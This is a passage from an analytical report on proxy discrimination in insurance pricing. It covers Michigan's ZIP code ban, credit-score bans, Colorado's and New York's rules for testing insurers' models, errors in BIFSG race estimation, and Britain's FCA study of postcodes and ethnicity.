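| Liberty Mutual, after | 76 | 41 | 50 |

The small rise for Black residents is not good evidence that the reform made matters worse. Each fifth is a fifth of the territories rather than of the population, so redrawing the map changes how many people live in the top fifth. The gap between Black and white residents narrowed at both companies because more white residents ended up in expensive territories.

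Average premiums provide a simpler test. If the ban had weakened the effect of location, prices should have fallen faster in Detroit than elsewhere. Rosanes reports in *Report finds Michigan auto insurance rates remain high despite reform law* that the state average fell from $3,106 in 2019 to $2,535, and the Detroit average from $6,314 to $5,146. Both fell by about 18 per cent, so the Detroit average was still about twice the state average. The figures come from the University of Michigan's Poverty Solutions initiative. Nothaft and Cooney of that initiative concluded in *Building on Michigan's Auto Insurance Reform Law* that the law had done nothing to reduce racial differences in price.

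The savings probably came from other parts of the law, which capped medical fees and let drivers buy less injury coverage. They may not have lasted. Nothaft told The Markup in 2024 that rates had returned to their earlier level.

Insurers objected that The Markup had ignored what they pay out in claims, and pointed to Detroit's dense traffic. The reporters found that density alone did not explain the pattern. Within Auto Club's most densely populated territories, over 70 per cent of Black residents but only about 25 per cent of white residents lived in the most expensive areas. Excluding cover for theft and other crime also made little difference. But crash rates, repair costs and lawsuits can vary between equally dense places, so these checks do not establish that insurers overcharge Detroit. They do show that location still heavily affects prices after a law that appeared to forbid it.

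### Whether other variables take up the effect

Michigan's ban on credit scores had a similar gap. A separate chapter of the *Insurance Code of 1956* defines a credit score as a number from 300 to 850 that a credit bureau assigns to measure credit risk. It defines an insurance score as a number that predicts insurance losses and is based at least partly on credit information. The law bans only credit scores from car insurance pricing. The Markup found no sign that any of the seven companies, which held 83 per cent of the market, had used ordinary credit scores before the reform. They had used insurance scores and could keep using them.

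Washington State restricted the use of credit history instead of ZIP codes. In March 2021 its insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule against using credit history to price car, home and renters' insurance. He argued that pandemic relief for borrowers had made credit records unreliable. The rule took effect in June, and a court overturned it in October. Kreidler adopted it again in 2022, but a judge found that he had exceeded his authority because a state statute specifically allowed credit scoring. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022) announced in August that he would not appeal.

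In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used this short ban as a natural experiment to study home insurance. They followed Washington policyholders through renewals, which let them account for lasting differences between people, such as past claims. Under the ban, homeowners with low credit scores paid around $175 less a year and those with high scores paid around $100 more. This erased about 70 per cent of the price gap between the two groups, but the gap quickly returned after the ban ended.

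Other variables therefore did not replace most of the effect in Washington, but insurers had little time or reason to look for substitutes. The rule let them replace each credit factor with a neutral one that kept their total premiums the same, and many probably expected to win in court.

California, Maryland and Massachusetts have banned the use of credit information in home insurance pricing since the early 2000s. Blonz and colleagues compared premiums between 2015 and 2024, adjusting for cover, location and disaster risk. In the rest of the country, homeowners in the lowest fifth of credit scores paid $382 a year more than those in the highest fifth. In the three states with bans, the gap was about $170. Insurers there can still use past claims, which could account for some of the remaining gap. These states also regulate insurance differently in other ways, so the bans may not fully explain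 why the gap is smaller.

Blonz and colleagues also examined why credit scores predict claims. The price gap was just as present among new homes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with poor credit claim more because they neglect repairs. Claims were more frequent in ZIP codes with lower average scores, and homeowners with low scores paid more for each dollar of predicted disaster damage. These findings support the view that credit scores predict claims partly because they are a proxy for income, and poorer people claim more readily. The evidence is indirect, because the policy records do not include individual claims.

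None of these results measure prices by race. Washington, D.C., gives a rough indication of the effect of a location ban with no exception for territories. The district forbids car insurers from pricing by location, yet its regulator found that Black policyholders paid more than white ones between 2019 and 2021, according to The Markup. Black policyholders also cost insurers more in claims. Removing location does not equalise average prices if the remaining factors also differ between groups.

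### Checking compliance

An official can easily confirm that an insurer does not use ZIP codes or race, but finding out whether a ban has changed what neighbourhoods pay is much harder. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Michigan does not require insurers to disclose rates by ZIP code or census tract. The Markup's reporters read more than 52,000 pages of filings and still could not match two companies' maps to the population. Officials can enforce the ban without collecting data on race, but judging its effect requires such data, which the reporters had to take from the census.

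California's rules are harder to describe than a ban, but they give officials more useful information to check, because insurers must submit their analysis as a computer file that lets an official recalculate every factor's weight. Nothaft and Cooney recommend that Michigan copy California by specifying which factors must count and by how much, instead of listing the ones insurers may not use.

### Who pays when location counts for less

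The objection that drivers in low-risk areas will pay more is correct in principle, but each driver's increase can be small when few people live in the expensive areas. If 10 per cent of drivers each get a $900 reduction, the other 90 per cent each pay $100 more.

Liberty Mutual's move to counties, for example, means that Detroit shares a price factor with its suburbs in Wayne County, where location now raises the base rate to 50 per cent above the state median. Allstate's base rates in Detroit are typically more than double its median. Cornelissen and colleagues want states to ban ZIP codes and any smaller areas from home insurance pricing so that more neighbourhoods share each other's risks. Their proposal would rule out the approach that Allstate and State Farm took in Michigan, but it would raise prices in cheaper suburbs.

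In 2001, the insurers' trade group said that restricting ZIP codes in California could drastically raise rates for good drivers in 51 of the state's 58 counties, according to Insurance Journal (2001). This was a lobbying group's forecast about a proposal, and it doesn't measure what happened after 2006.

Price limits also give insurers a reason to avoid customers in areas where they lose money. Proposition 103 partly addresses this by entitling drivers with good records to buy a discounted policy from the insurer of their choice. Michigan's law forbids insurers to refuse cover because of location, though a high enough price can also leave drivers without cover. Before the reform, an estimated 60 per cent of Detroit drivers had no insurance.

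The evidence that restrictions on location drive insurers out is weaker. *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* argues that California's system is slow and inflexible and severely strains the market in bad times. But it mainly criticizes how the state approves rates, which would be a problem even if insurers could price location freely. California froze car insurance rates during the pandemic, and prices then rose by nearly 40 per cent in 2024 as some insurers sought large increases. The average full-coverage premium fell by $208 in 2025, to $2,309, according to Axios (2026). Michigan offers little evidence either way, because insurers there could keep pricing by location after redrawing their maps.

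## Colorado and New York: insurers that must test their models

California and Michigan restrict the information that insurers may use. Colorado and New York let insurers keep using most of their data but expect them to test whether it leads to worse results for protected groups. Such a test can catch a proxy that no list of banned variables includes. But insurers must first find out or estimate their customers' race, and someone has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Colorado passed its testing law in 2021 but had not specified a test by June 2026. New York set out the steps of an assessment in 2024 but did not set a pass mark.

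### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado law on 6 July 2021, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Colorado Governor Signs Bill Targeted at Unfair Discrimination in Insurance* (2021). The law covers external consumer data, meaning information that insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting. Its text in the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), lists credit scores, location, shopping habits, social media habits, home ownership, education and court records as examples. The law applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims handling, but exempts title insurance and most commercial policies.

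An insurer discriminates unfairly under this law if its external data correlate with a protected attribute and their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. Intent is irrelevant, so the law goes further than most state bans on racial discrimination in insurance. Schwarcz found that courts and regulators applied those bans only to the open use of race and to intentional proxies.

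It is unclear how the part about reasonable correlation applies to a pure proxy. In the town with two postcodes, premiums matched average claims, so the insurer could argue that the outcome does not exceed the correlation with losses. A regulator could reply that the correlation is unreasonable because it comes entirely from group membership. The statute leaves such questions to the state's insurance commissioner, who must write testing rules for each type of insurance after consulting insurers and consumer representatives. The commissioner must also consider whether the rules would threaten insurers' solvency.

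Insurers do not have to ask customers about race, and they get a reasonable period to correct a model that fails. The documents they give the regulator are confidential, and private plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence. American lenders have no such protection when they estimate the race of past applicants. Confidentiality should make insurers more willing to look for problems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results unless the commissioner publishes them in aggregate.

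### The draft test for life insurers

In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance released its first proposed test, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data*. The draft would have required life insurers that use external data to run the test every year by estimating their applicants' race, comparing approvals and prices across groups, and looking for the variables behind any large gap.

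Insurers would have estimated race using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). BISG, an older version that doesn't use first names, comes from health care research. Federal agencies relied on this kind of estimate in discrimination cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Republican staff in the House of Representatives called the method "junk science".

Both methods use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new information. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. The applicant lives on a block where a Black person is three times as likely to live as a white person. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

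0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67

BIFSG adds the first name in the same way. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the probability falls to

0.4 × 3 × 1 / (0.4 × 3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 × 2) = 0.50

The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for instance when relatives who share a surname live near one another.

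Next, the insurer would run a regression to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. A second regression would compare premiums per $1,000 of cover. Both could adjust for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use, but not for other aspects of health. The insurer would have to investigate a gap only if it was statistically significant and also reached a threshold:

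- **Approvals:** a difference of at least 5 percentage points.
- **Premiums:** a price at least 5 per cent above the average for all policies.

A small insurer could pass because it has too little data for a gap in approval rates to be statistically significant. Suppose an insurer approves 90 per cent of its 5,000 white applicants and 84 per cent of its Black applicants. If it has 1,000 Black applicants, the 6-point gap is significant and the insurer must look for the cause. If it has only 100, the gap is not significant and testing stops. With the equivalence test that Huang and Hooker applied in Illinois, the result would instead have been insufficient information.

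The premium threshold has a different weakness, because the average for all policies includes the group's own premiums. If half of an insurer's customers are Hispanic and pay 8 per cent more than everyone else, they pay only 3.8 per cent more than the overall average, so the insurer would pass.

### The search for the responsible variables

An insurer that crossed a threshold would fit two more regressions of its decisions or prices on all its variables, including medical ones, and would add estimated race to one of them. If the weight on any external variable differed between the two regressions, that variable and any model using it would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer would then have to correct the problem immediately.

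This is the coefficient-shift test from the Illinois audit, but with no minimum size for the shift. Adding a variable to a regression almost always changes the other coefficients at least slightly, so nearly every external variable would fail.

The test could also miss a perfect proxy, because it examines the insurer's prices and not its claims. In the town with two postcodes, a regression of price on postcode gives the northern postcode a weight of $120. Adding group membership leaves that weight unchanged, because everyone in a postcode pays the same price whatever their group. The postcode therefore passes the test, although it predicts claims only by revealing group membership. In a regression of claims, adding group membership would reduce the weight from $120 to zero.

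Real pricing formulas are more complicated than the regression, so some weights would usually shift anyway, but the size of the shift would depend partly on how well the regression fit the formula. A rule that used claims, or deaths for life insurance, would come closer to showing why a variable predicts losses. It would also need many years of data, since few life insurance customers die in any one year.

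### How errors in estimated race distort the results

The draft treats a person's estimated race as if it were their actual race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) examined the consequences in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, using voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Their sample was 1.85 million licensed drivers in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They gave each person the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then assigned everyone to the racial group with the highest BIFSG probability.

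Of the people whom BIFSG labelled Black, 74 per cent were Black and 22 per cent were white. It also labelled about a third of the Black drivers white. Both errors make the groups look more alike. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 more than everyone else. The group labelled Black, which is 74 per cent Black, would pay on average $74 more than drivers who are not Black. The group labelled white, which is 11 per cent Black, would pay $11 more. The measured gap would be $63 instead of $100.

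At that rate, a true gap of 7 per cent would look like 4.4 per cent and fall below the threshold in Colorado's draft. The exact shrinkage would differ in Colorado because its population is different.

However, the measured gaps in North Carolina did not always shrink. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white drivers. The middle column shows the gap the researchers would expect if mislabelling only mixed the groups.

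| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

The gap for Black drivers grew because both BIFSG's errors and premiums depend on where people live. Suppose two areas have equal populations, and everyone pays $500 in the north and $400 in the south. Black drivers make up 80 per cent of the north and 20 per cent of the south, and the rest are white. Black drivers then pay $480 on average and white drivers $420, a gap of $60. If names don't help predict race, BIFSG will label everyone in the north Black and everyone in the south white, and the gap will appear to be $100.

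The North Carolina results fit this explanation. For every 100 Black drivers that a ZIP code had above its proportionate share, BIFSG estimates showed about 122. Some of the errors were still correlated with premiums after the researchers accounted for each area's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. Adjusted for age and sex, the premium gap between Black and white drivers was $3.26 a month using BIFSG and $2.55 using self-reported race. Adjusting for local economic conditions as well reduced both figures, but the BIFSG estimate was still about 30 per cent too high.

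In this dataset, premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so errors linked to addresses matter more than they would in most audits. A life insurer's decisions depend heavily on health, and the shrinking effect might be stronger there. Earlier studies of lending that Xin and colleagues review also found errors in both directions, so a regulator can't correct the results by scaling every gap up or down. Xin and colleagues recommend using such tests to find possible problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest letting trusted third parties hold real demographic data, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for calculating prices.

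### The missing testing standard

Life insurers objected that the draft was too rigid. The American Council of Life Insurers proposed its own version on 17 June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The council's version would have given insurers more choice over control variables and methods of estimating race, and would have compared racial groups only after accounting for the output of the insurer's model.

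That last change would have removed most of the test's value for finding proxies. Suppose a model gives each applicant a risk score, and the insurer charges the same price to everyone with the same score. The industry's test would find no gap, even if the score consisted entirely of proxies for race. It could detect only unequal treatment that the insurer added after calculating the score.

Colorado had adopted neither version by June 2026. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), issued that October, excused life insurers from describing testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports, with later reports still due to include it. On 10 June 2026 the regulator removed the waiver's end date. The waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules for their type of insurance, according to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary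 by the compliance company ResourcePro.

Insurers must still comply with Regulation 10-1-1, which has applied to life insurance since November 2023. On 20 August 2025, the regulator extended it to car and health insurance, effective 15 October (Debevoise, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*, 2025). For car insurers, external data include credit scores, location and driving data from devices in cars.

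The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1 Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* sets rules for how insurers oversee their use of external data. The board of directors, or one of its committees, must supervise a system for finding and correcting unfair discrimination. Insurers must keep an up-to-date list of their data sources and models, document how they choose vendors, and monitor whether models become less accurate over time. They must give people enough information to act on an adverse decision. The 2021 law protects many attributes, including sex, religion and disability, but the regulation requires insurers to look only for racial discrimination.

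Each insurer summarises its compliance in an annual report of no more than ten pages, due on 1 December for life insurers and 1 July for car and health insurers. An officer must certify that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan to correct its failings. An insurer that uses no external data must certify that instead. The regulator therefore learns whether a company has a process for finding racial gaps, but not whether such gaps exist. According to Debevoise, the final regulation also left out a proposed requirement that insurers document an evaluation of external data for bias.

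### The repeal of Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed a separate AI Act that also covered lenders. Its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination might have partly made up for the loss of the effects test in federal credit rules. But Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

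The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision. It lists lending and insurance among the areas it covers. A company must give notice that it uses such a system. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to find out what kinds of personal data the system used. A lender can meet these requirements with its federal refusal notice if that notice contains the same information.

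People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. They cannot demand that a score or prediction be corrected. The right to correct data would therefore not help an applicant whose accurate address served as a proxy for race. A company can also give every notice properly without comparing its results across racial groups.

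### New York's assessment before use

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. It applies to every type of insurance, but only to underwriting and pricing. Unlike Colorado's law, it also covers AI systems that use no external data. The letter is guidance on existing law and creates no new legal duties. But such letters often indicate what the regulator plans to enforce, according to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024).

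*NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) summarises what an insurer should be able to show before using external data. Accepted actuarial standards and actual or reasonably expected experience must both support the data. Each variable must also have a statistically significant, rational and "not unfairly discriminatory" relationship with the risk. The hypothetical insurer that charged renters more would probably meet the significance and rationality requirements, because renting predicted claims and the insurer had a plausible explanation involving street parking.

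In the proxy assessment, the insurer should check whether external data correlate with a protected attribute in a way that may result in unfair discrimination. If they do, it should consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires their use.

Lawyers can read this in two ways. The broad reading treats any correlated variable as a proxy that needs a justification. Debevoise prefers a narrower reading, which covers only variables that are predictive largely because of their link to the protected group. An insurer could then show that a variable is not a proxy by demonstrating that it still predicts claims after controlling for race. Debevoise advises insurers, and its reading favours them, but that reading is close to the compromise that Schwarcz proposed.

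The letter then sets out a wider assessment in three steps:

1. Does the data source or AI system have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers? If not, the assessment can end.
2. Is there a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation? If not, the insurer should change the system and start again.
3. Is there a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet the insurer's business needs? If so, the insurer should adopt it and test again.

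These steps closely resemble the effects test that the CFPB removed from Regulation B in 2026. But a lender usually faced that test only after an examiner or a plaintiff had found a gap. A New York insurer should carry out the assessment before it starts using a system, after any important change, and regularly after that. If it finds no better alternative, it should repeat the search at least once a year. It could search the way Upstart's monitor did. The word "reasonably" doesn't specify how much accuracy the insurer must give up, and Upstart and its monitor never agreed on that question.

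### How insurers can measure a gap in New York

New York encourages insurers to use several statistical measures but sets no threshold for any of them. The choice of measure can change how serious a gap looks. If an insurer approves 98 per cent of white applicants and 96 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which looks nearly equal, but the odds of refusal are about twice as high for Black applicants. Reporting only the first figure would be misleading. The gap would not have counted under Colorado's draft, because it is less than 5 percentage points.

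Under the letter, insurers are not expected to collect new demographic data. New York has banned questions about race on insurance forms since 1964. Insurers may use data they already hold or accepted statistical estimates. The letter mentions BISG as an example but does not endorse it. If insurers use BISG, the errors that Xin and colleagues found could affect New York's assessments too.

Debevoise expects insurers to test mainly for race and perhaps sex. State law also protects religious belief, disability, marital status and victims of domestic violence, but insurers are likely to leave many of these untested because names and addresses reveal much less about most of them.

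### Documentation and reasons in New York

The insurer should also be able to explain how its system works and why each piece of external data is logically connected to a person's risk. Insurers can still use complex models, but having to explain them makes them harder to defend. The insurer should keep an inventory of its systems, including those under development and those it has recently retired. It should document their inputs, purposes, limits, changes and test results, and show these records to the regulator on request.

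An insurer that buys a system from a vendor keeps these responsibilities and cannot rely solely on the vendor's assurance that the product does not discriminate. Alvarez and colleagues note that the final letter also encourages contracts that give insurers the right to audit vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators.

Customers who receive an adverse underwriting or pricing decision should get specific reasons, including the source of the information behind it. The insurer must tell them whether it uses AI or data from outside vendors, and must say that they can ask for the specific data that led to the decision. It cannot justify vague reasons by saying that a vendor's algorithm is secret. Like credit refusal notices, these notices don't show how the insurer treats other people, so they would rarely reveal a proxy.

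### The national commissioners' model bulletin

Most other states have taken a less demanding approach. In late 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can choose to issue. By July 2024, 13 jurisdictions had issued it with few or no changes, according to Alvarez and colleagues.

The bulletin tells insurers to maintain a written programme to ensure that their AI systems comply with existing law, and it lists the documents that a regulator may request during an investigation. It also calls for insurers to test for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination, but it relies on each state's existing definition of unfair discrimination. In a state that prohibits only open or intentional racial discrimination, an insurer could follow the bulletin and still use a variable that is an unintended proxy for race.

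New York did not follow the bulletin (Locke Lord, *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*, 2024), but it did borrow the bulletin's suggested contract terms for vendors. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Colorado | New York | Model bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Statute and binding regulation | Guidance on existing law | Guidance for states to adopt |
| Activities | All, including marketing and claims | Underwriting and pricing | All, including marketing and claims |
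| Test for unequal outcomes | Required by law, method not set by June 2026 | Three steps, with measures chosen by the insurer | General testing for bias |

New York's guidance is more specific than Colorado's binding rules about what an insurer should do when it finds a gap. Colorado's draft was even more specific, but the state never put it into force.

### The dispute over "proxy discrimination"

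The commissioners have struggled to agree on what insurers should test for. At the NAIC's 2024 summer meeting in Chicago, its Special Committee on Race and Insurance debated whether regulators needed the idea of proxy discrimination at all (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance*).

Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, argued that the term "proxy discrimination" was a distraction. He said that regulators worried about disparate impact could debate it directly, and that the term already had different meanings in employment and credit. Kay Noonan, the NAIC's general counsel, said that regulators would need to agree on definitions before they could write further guidance.

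Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied that AI made unintended proxy discrimination likely, if not inevitable. He asked why insurance customers should not have the same protection from disparate impact as customers of other financial companies. He also warned that state inaction would invite a federal response.

Robert Gordon of APCIA, the insurers' association, defined proxy discrimination as intentional. Young drivers have more accidents, and in California they are disproportionately Hispanic. In his view, an insurer breaks the law if it charges young drivers more in order to harm Hispanic customers, but not if it does so because age predicts accidents. He also argued that car insurance prices are higher in minority areas because of "place, not race", since claims cost more in cities. Location explains some of the difference, but in the Illinois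 data the gap in quotes was much larger than the gap in losses.

Ommen's objection works well against Gordon's definition. If proxy discrimination has to be intentional, it is a form of disparate treatment, and regulators hardly need a separate term for it. His objection also works against people who apply the term to every unequal effect, since that is already called disparate impact.

It is weaker against the definition that Prince and Schwarcz use, which depends on why a variable predicts claims. They would agree with Gordon that charging young drivers more is not proxy discrimination against Hispanic customers, as long as youth predicts accidents equally well within each ethnic group. But they would object to the clothing-store variable, which Gordon would allow if the insurer did not want to discriminate by sex. A ban based on their definition would let insurers keep many predictors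 that affect groups unequally, so it should worry insurers less than general liability for disparate impact. Regulators would still need data on the protected attribute to enforce the ban.

Kochenburger's comparison with credit is much weaker now than it was at the time of the meeting. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, borrowers outside the mortgage market depend mostly on state law for that protection, as insurance customers do. The kind of federal response he warned about also looks unlikely while the executive order against disparate-impact liability remains in effect.

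## Britain: postcodes, ethnicity and the Equality Act

Colorado and New York expect each insurer to look for racial gaps in its own results. In Britain, a charity supplied the early evidence on car insurance prices and ethnicity, and the regulator followed with a much larger study. British law goes further than most American insurance law because a neutral pricing factor can be unlawful even if the insurer did not intend harm.

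### The "ethnicity penalty"

In March 2022 the advice charity Citizens Advice published two pieces of research. The first examined car insurance spending in the budgets of about 18,000 people who had asked the charity for help with debt in 2021. People of colour spent on average £250 a year more than white people, and the gap remained after the charity controlled for gender, age and income.

In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis for the charity with about 15,000 clients from 2022 and found almost the same gap. Black clients spent an estimated £910 a year, Asian clients £827 and white clients £612. The regression explained only a fifth of the variation in spending and did not include clients' cars, mileage, claims or addresses, any of which could have contributed to the gap. The clients' average income was just under £18,000, so they may not be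 typical of British drivers.

For the second part of the 2022 research, which looked at location, Citizens Advice commissioned 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. It kept most details the same, including job, car and no-claims history. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where more than half of residents were people of colour than in mostly white ones. In one low-crime area where most residents were people of colour, the average quote was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime.

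As in the Illinois audit, everyone in an expensive postcode pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity. The charity calculated that 26 per cent of people of colour in England, but 2 per cent of white people, live in areas like the expensive ones it tested. If living in one of those areas adds £283 to a premium, the areas raise the average for people of colour by about £68 more than the average for white people. Much of the £250 gap among the charity's clients therefore probably has other causes, such as differences in prices between less diverse areas, or in cars and driving records.

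James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, and that two people in the same postcode who differ only in ethnicity pay the same premium (The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*). The BBC later ran a similar exercise that took crime and road accidents into account. Insurers responded that an area's claims history is a key factor in the prices charged there, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*.

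Citizens Advice had tested whether crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could explain the difference, and concluded that they could not. But eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of four risk factors from the effect of ethnicity. Public accident figures may also poorly predict what insurers pay for thefts and repairs. The charity had no claims data, so it could not test the insurers' main argument.

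### The regulator's study of six million policies

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, could obtain that data. It published its results in December 2025, and *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) reported on them that month. The study, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues), used policies from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57 per cent of the market. Removing cancelled, multi-car and incomplete records left 6.1 million policies. The researchers matched each policyholder's postcode to census figures for a small area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

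Average premiums rose with an area's share of minority ethnic residents. So did expected claims cost, which is the amount that an insurer's own model predicts it will pay out on a policy. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the regression

log(premium) = a + 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × minority share + other factors

The other factors include the customer's age group, whether the area is urban, how long the customer has held the policy, and the insurer. The model also allows for unmeasured differences between areas. It explains about 83 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of premiums. The table shows the results for some of the places the FCA selected.

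| Place | Minority ethnic share | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The last column compares each place with a hypothetical area where everyone is white. Before adjustment, the difference for Luton was almost £300, so expected claims and the other factors account for about 90 per cent of it.

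The published figure for Luton is lower than the regression implies. Barakov and colleagues' *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* reports a coefficient of 0.178 in its full results. This implies that premiums in Luton are e^(0.178 × 0.43), or 1.08, times those in an otherwise similar all-white area, a difference of about £46, which is still small compared with £300. The same calculation for Ipswich gives the published £4, and the FCA does not explain why its figures for more diverse places differ from the calculated ones.

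The FCA does not know what causes the remaining gap. Barakov and colleagues suggest it may reflect overheads, risks not captured in the expected claims figures, or an extra charge for uncertainty where an insurer has little data. Reynolds, summarising the findings in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, adds motoring convictions and unspecified "behavioural factors". If the behavioural factors include a tendency not to shop around, part of the gap would be due to price optimisation.

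The results are also averages across insurers, so one company could have a much larger unexplained gap than the market as a whole. The FCA published no figures for individual companies. The main analysis combines all minority groups and therefore gives no separate result for Black drivers, who had the largest gap in the charity's data.

### What expected claims costs can hide

The study tests whether insurers charge more in diverse areas than their own predictions of claims would justify, but not whether those predictions rely on proxies. In the town with two postcodes, where the postcode was purely a proxy, premiums matched expected claims, so the FCA's regression would find no unexplained gap. The test that life insurers proposed in Colorado had the same weakness.

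Barakov and colleagues compared expected claims costs with what insurers actually paid. If the models had exaggerated the risk in diverse areas, expected costs would have exceeded actual costs by more where the minority share was higher. The excess was roughly constant, except in the most diverse tenth of areas, where it was slightly larger. This is reassuring, but 53 per cent of the actual claims figures were missing or zero, and the researchers could not always tell whether a zero meant that nobody had claimed. When they excluded the zeros, actual costs rose faster with diversity than expected costs did.

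Better claims data would show more reliably whether insurers overcharge diverse areas as a whole, but an analyst would still need to know the ethnicity of individual drivers to find a pure proxy. The researchers describe their analysis as descriptive, not causal.

### A postcode factor under section 19

Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* defines indirect discrimination. For a postcode factor, the test has four parts:

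1. The insurer applies the same "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone.
2. It puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race, at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. It puts the person who complains at that disadvantage.
4. The insurer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

A postcode factor easily meets the first condition. The second is likely to hold if people of colour more often live in expensive postcodes. An insurer might object that only customers with the same expected claims should be compared, which would remove most of the gap in premiums. But that argument seems to fit better under the fourth condition, where the insurer has to justify the difference. The third condition limits who can complain, since a Black driver in an expensive postcode would meet it but one in a cheap postcode would not.

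Most of the dispute would therefore concern justification. Matching prices to risk is very probably a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to judge. In the example used to explain discrimination-free pricing, only $20 of the $90 price gap between two areas reflected the areas themselves. The other $70 came from the areas' link to group membership.

A claimant could argue that a $20 difference would be enough to reflect the area's risk. The insurer could answer that the $90 difference reflects expected claims more accurately, and that rivals would undercut it if it priced less accurately. A court would have to decide whether accuracy gained from a proxy for race can justify the higher price. The FCA's study helps insurers show that prices follow claims, but it does not settle that question.

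Under section 19 an insurer can discriminate without meaning to, so British insurers cannot defend themselves simply by saying that they don't use ethnicity. The CFPB's 2026 rule for American lenders, by contrast, covers only intentional proxies. In *What to do about discriminatory pricing?*, a policy paper for Citizens Advice, Cook and Mendes da Costa (2023) stress that the insurer must justify an unequal outcome with evidence. Companies had told them that on-street parking, local crime or distance from a mechanic might explain the gap, but had not produced a statistical analysis to support this.

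The law treats age more leniently than race. Barakov and colleagues say that insurers may charge age groups different prices if they can show that the differences reflect risk. They mention no similar allowance for race, and Cook and Mendes da Costa apply the ordinary proportionality test to race.

Poverty is not a protected characteristic. Low-income households can pay over £300 a year extra for car insurance, according to Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025). To challenge this under the Equality Act, a driver who pays more for living in a poor area would have to show that the practice disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority.

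### The courts and the Consumer Duty

The courts can decide whether an insurer's justification is good enough. Cook and Mendes da Costa think a specialist regulator could do this more efficiently because it understands the market. They wanted the FCA to set out what counts as an adequate justification and to make a named executive at each insurer responsible for complying with the Act.

The most important of the FCA's own rules is the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 and requires financial companies, including lenders, to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* explains that, in pricing, companies should check whether customers who share a protected characteristic get worse outcomes than others, investigate the cause and correct any problem. Their boards must review the results at least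 once a year.
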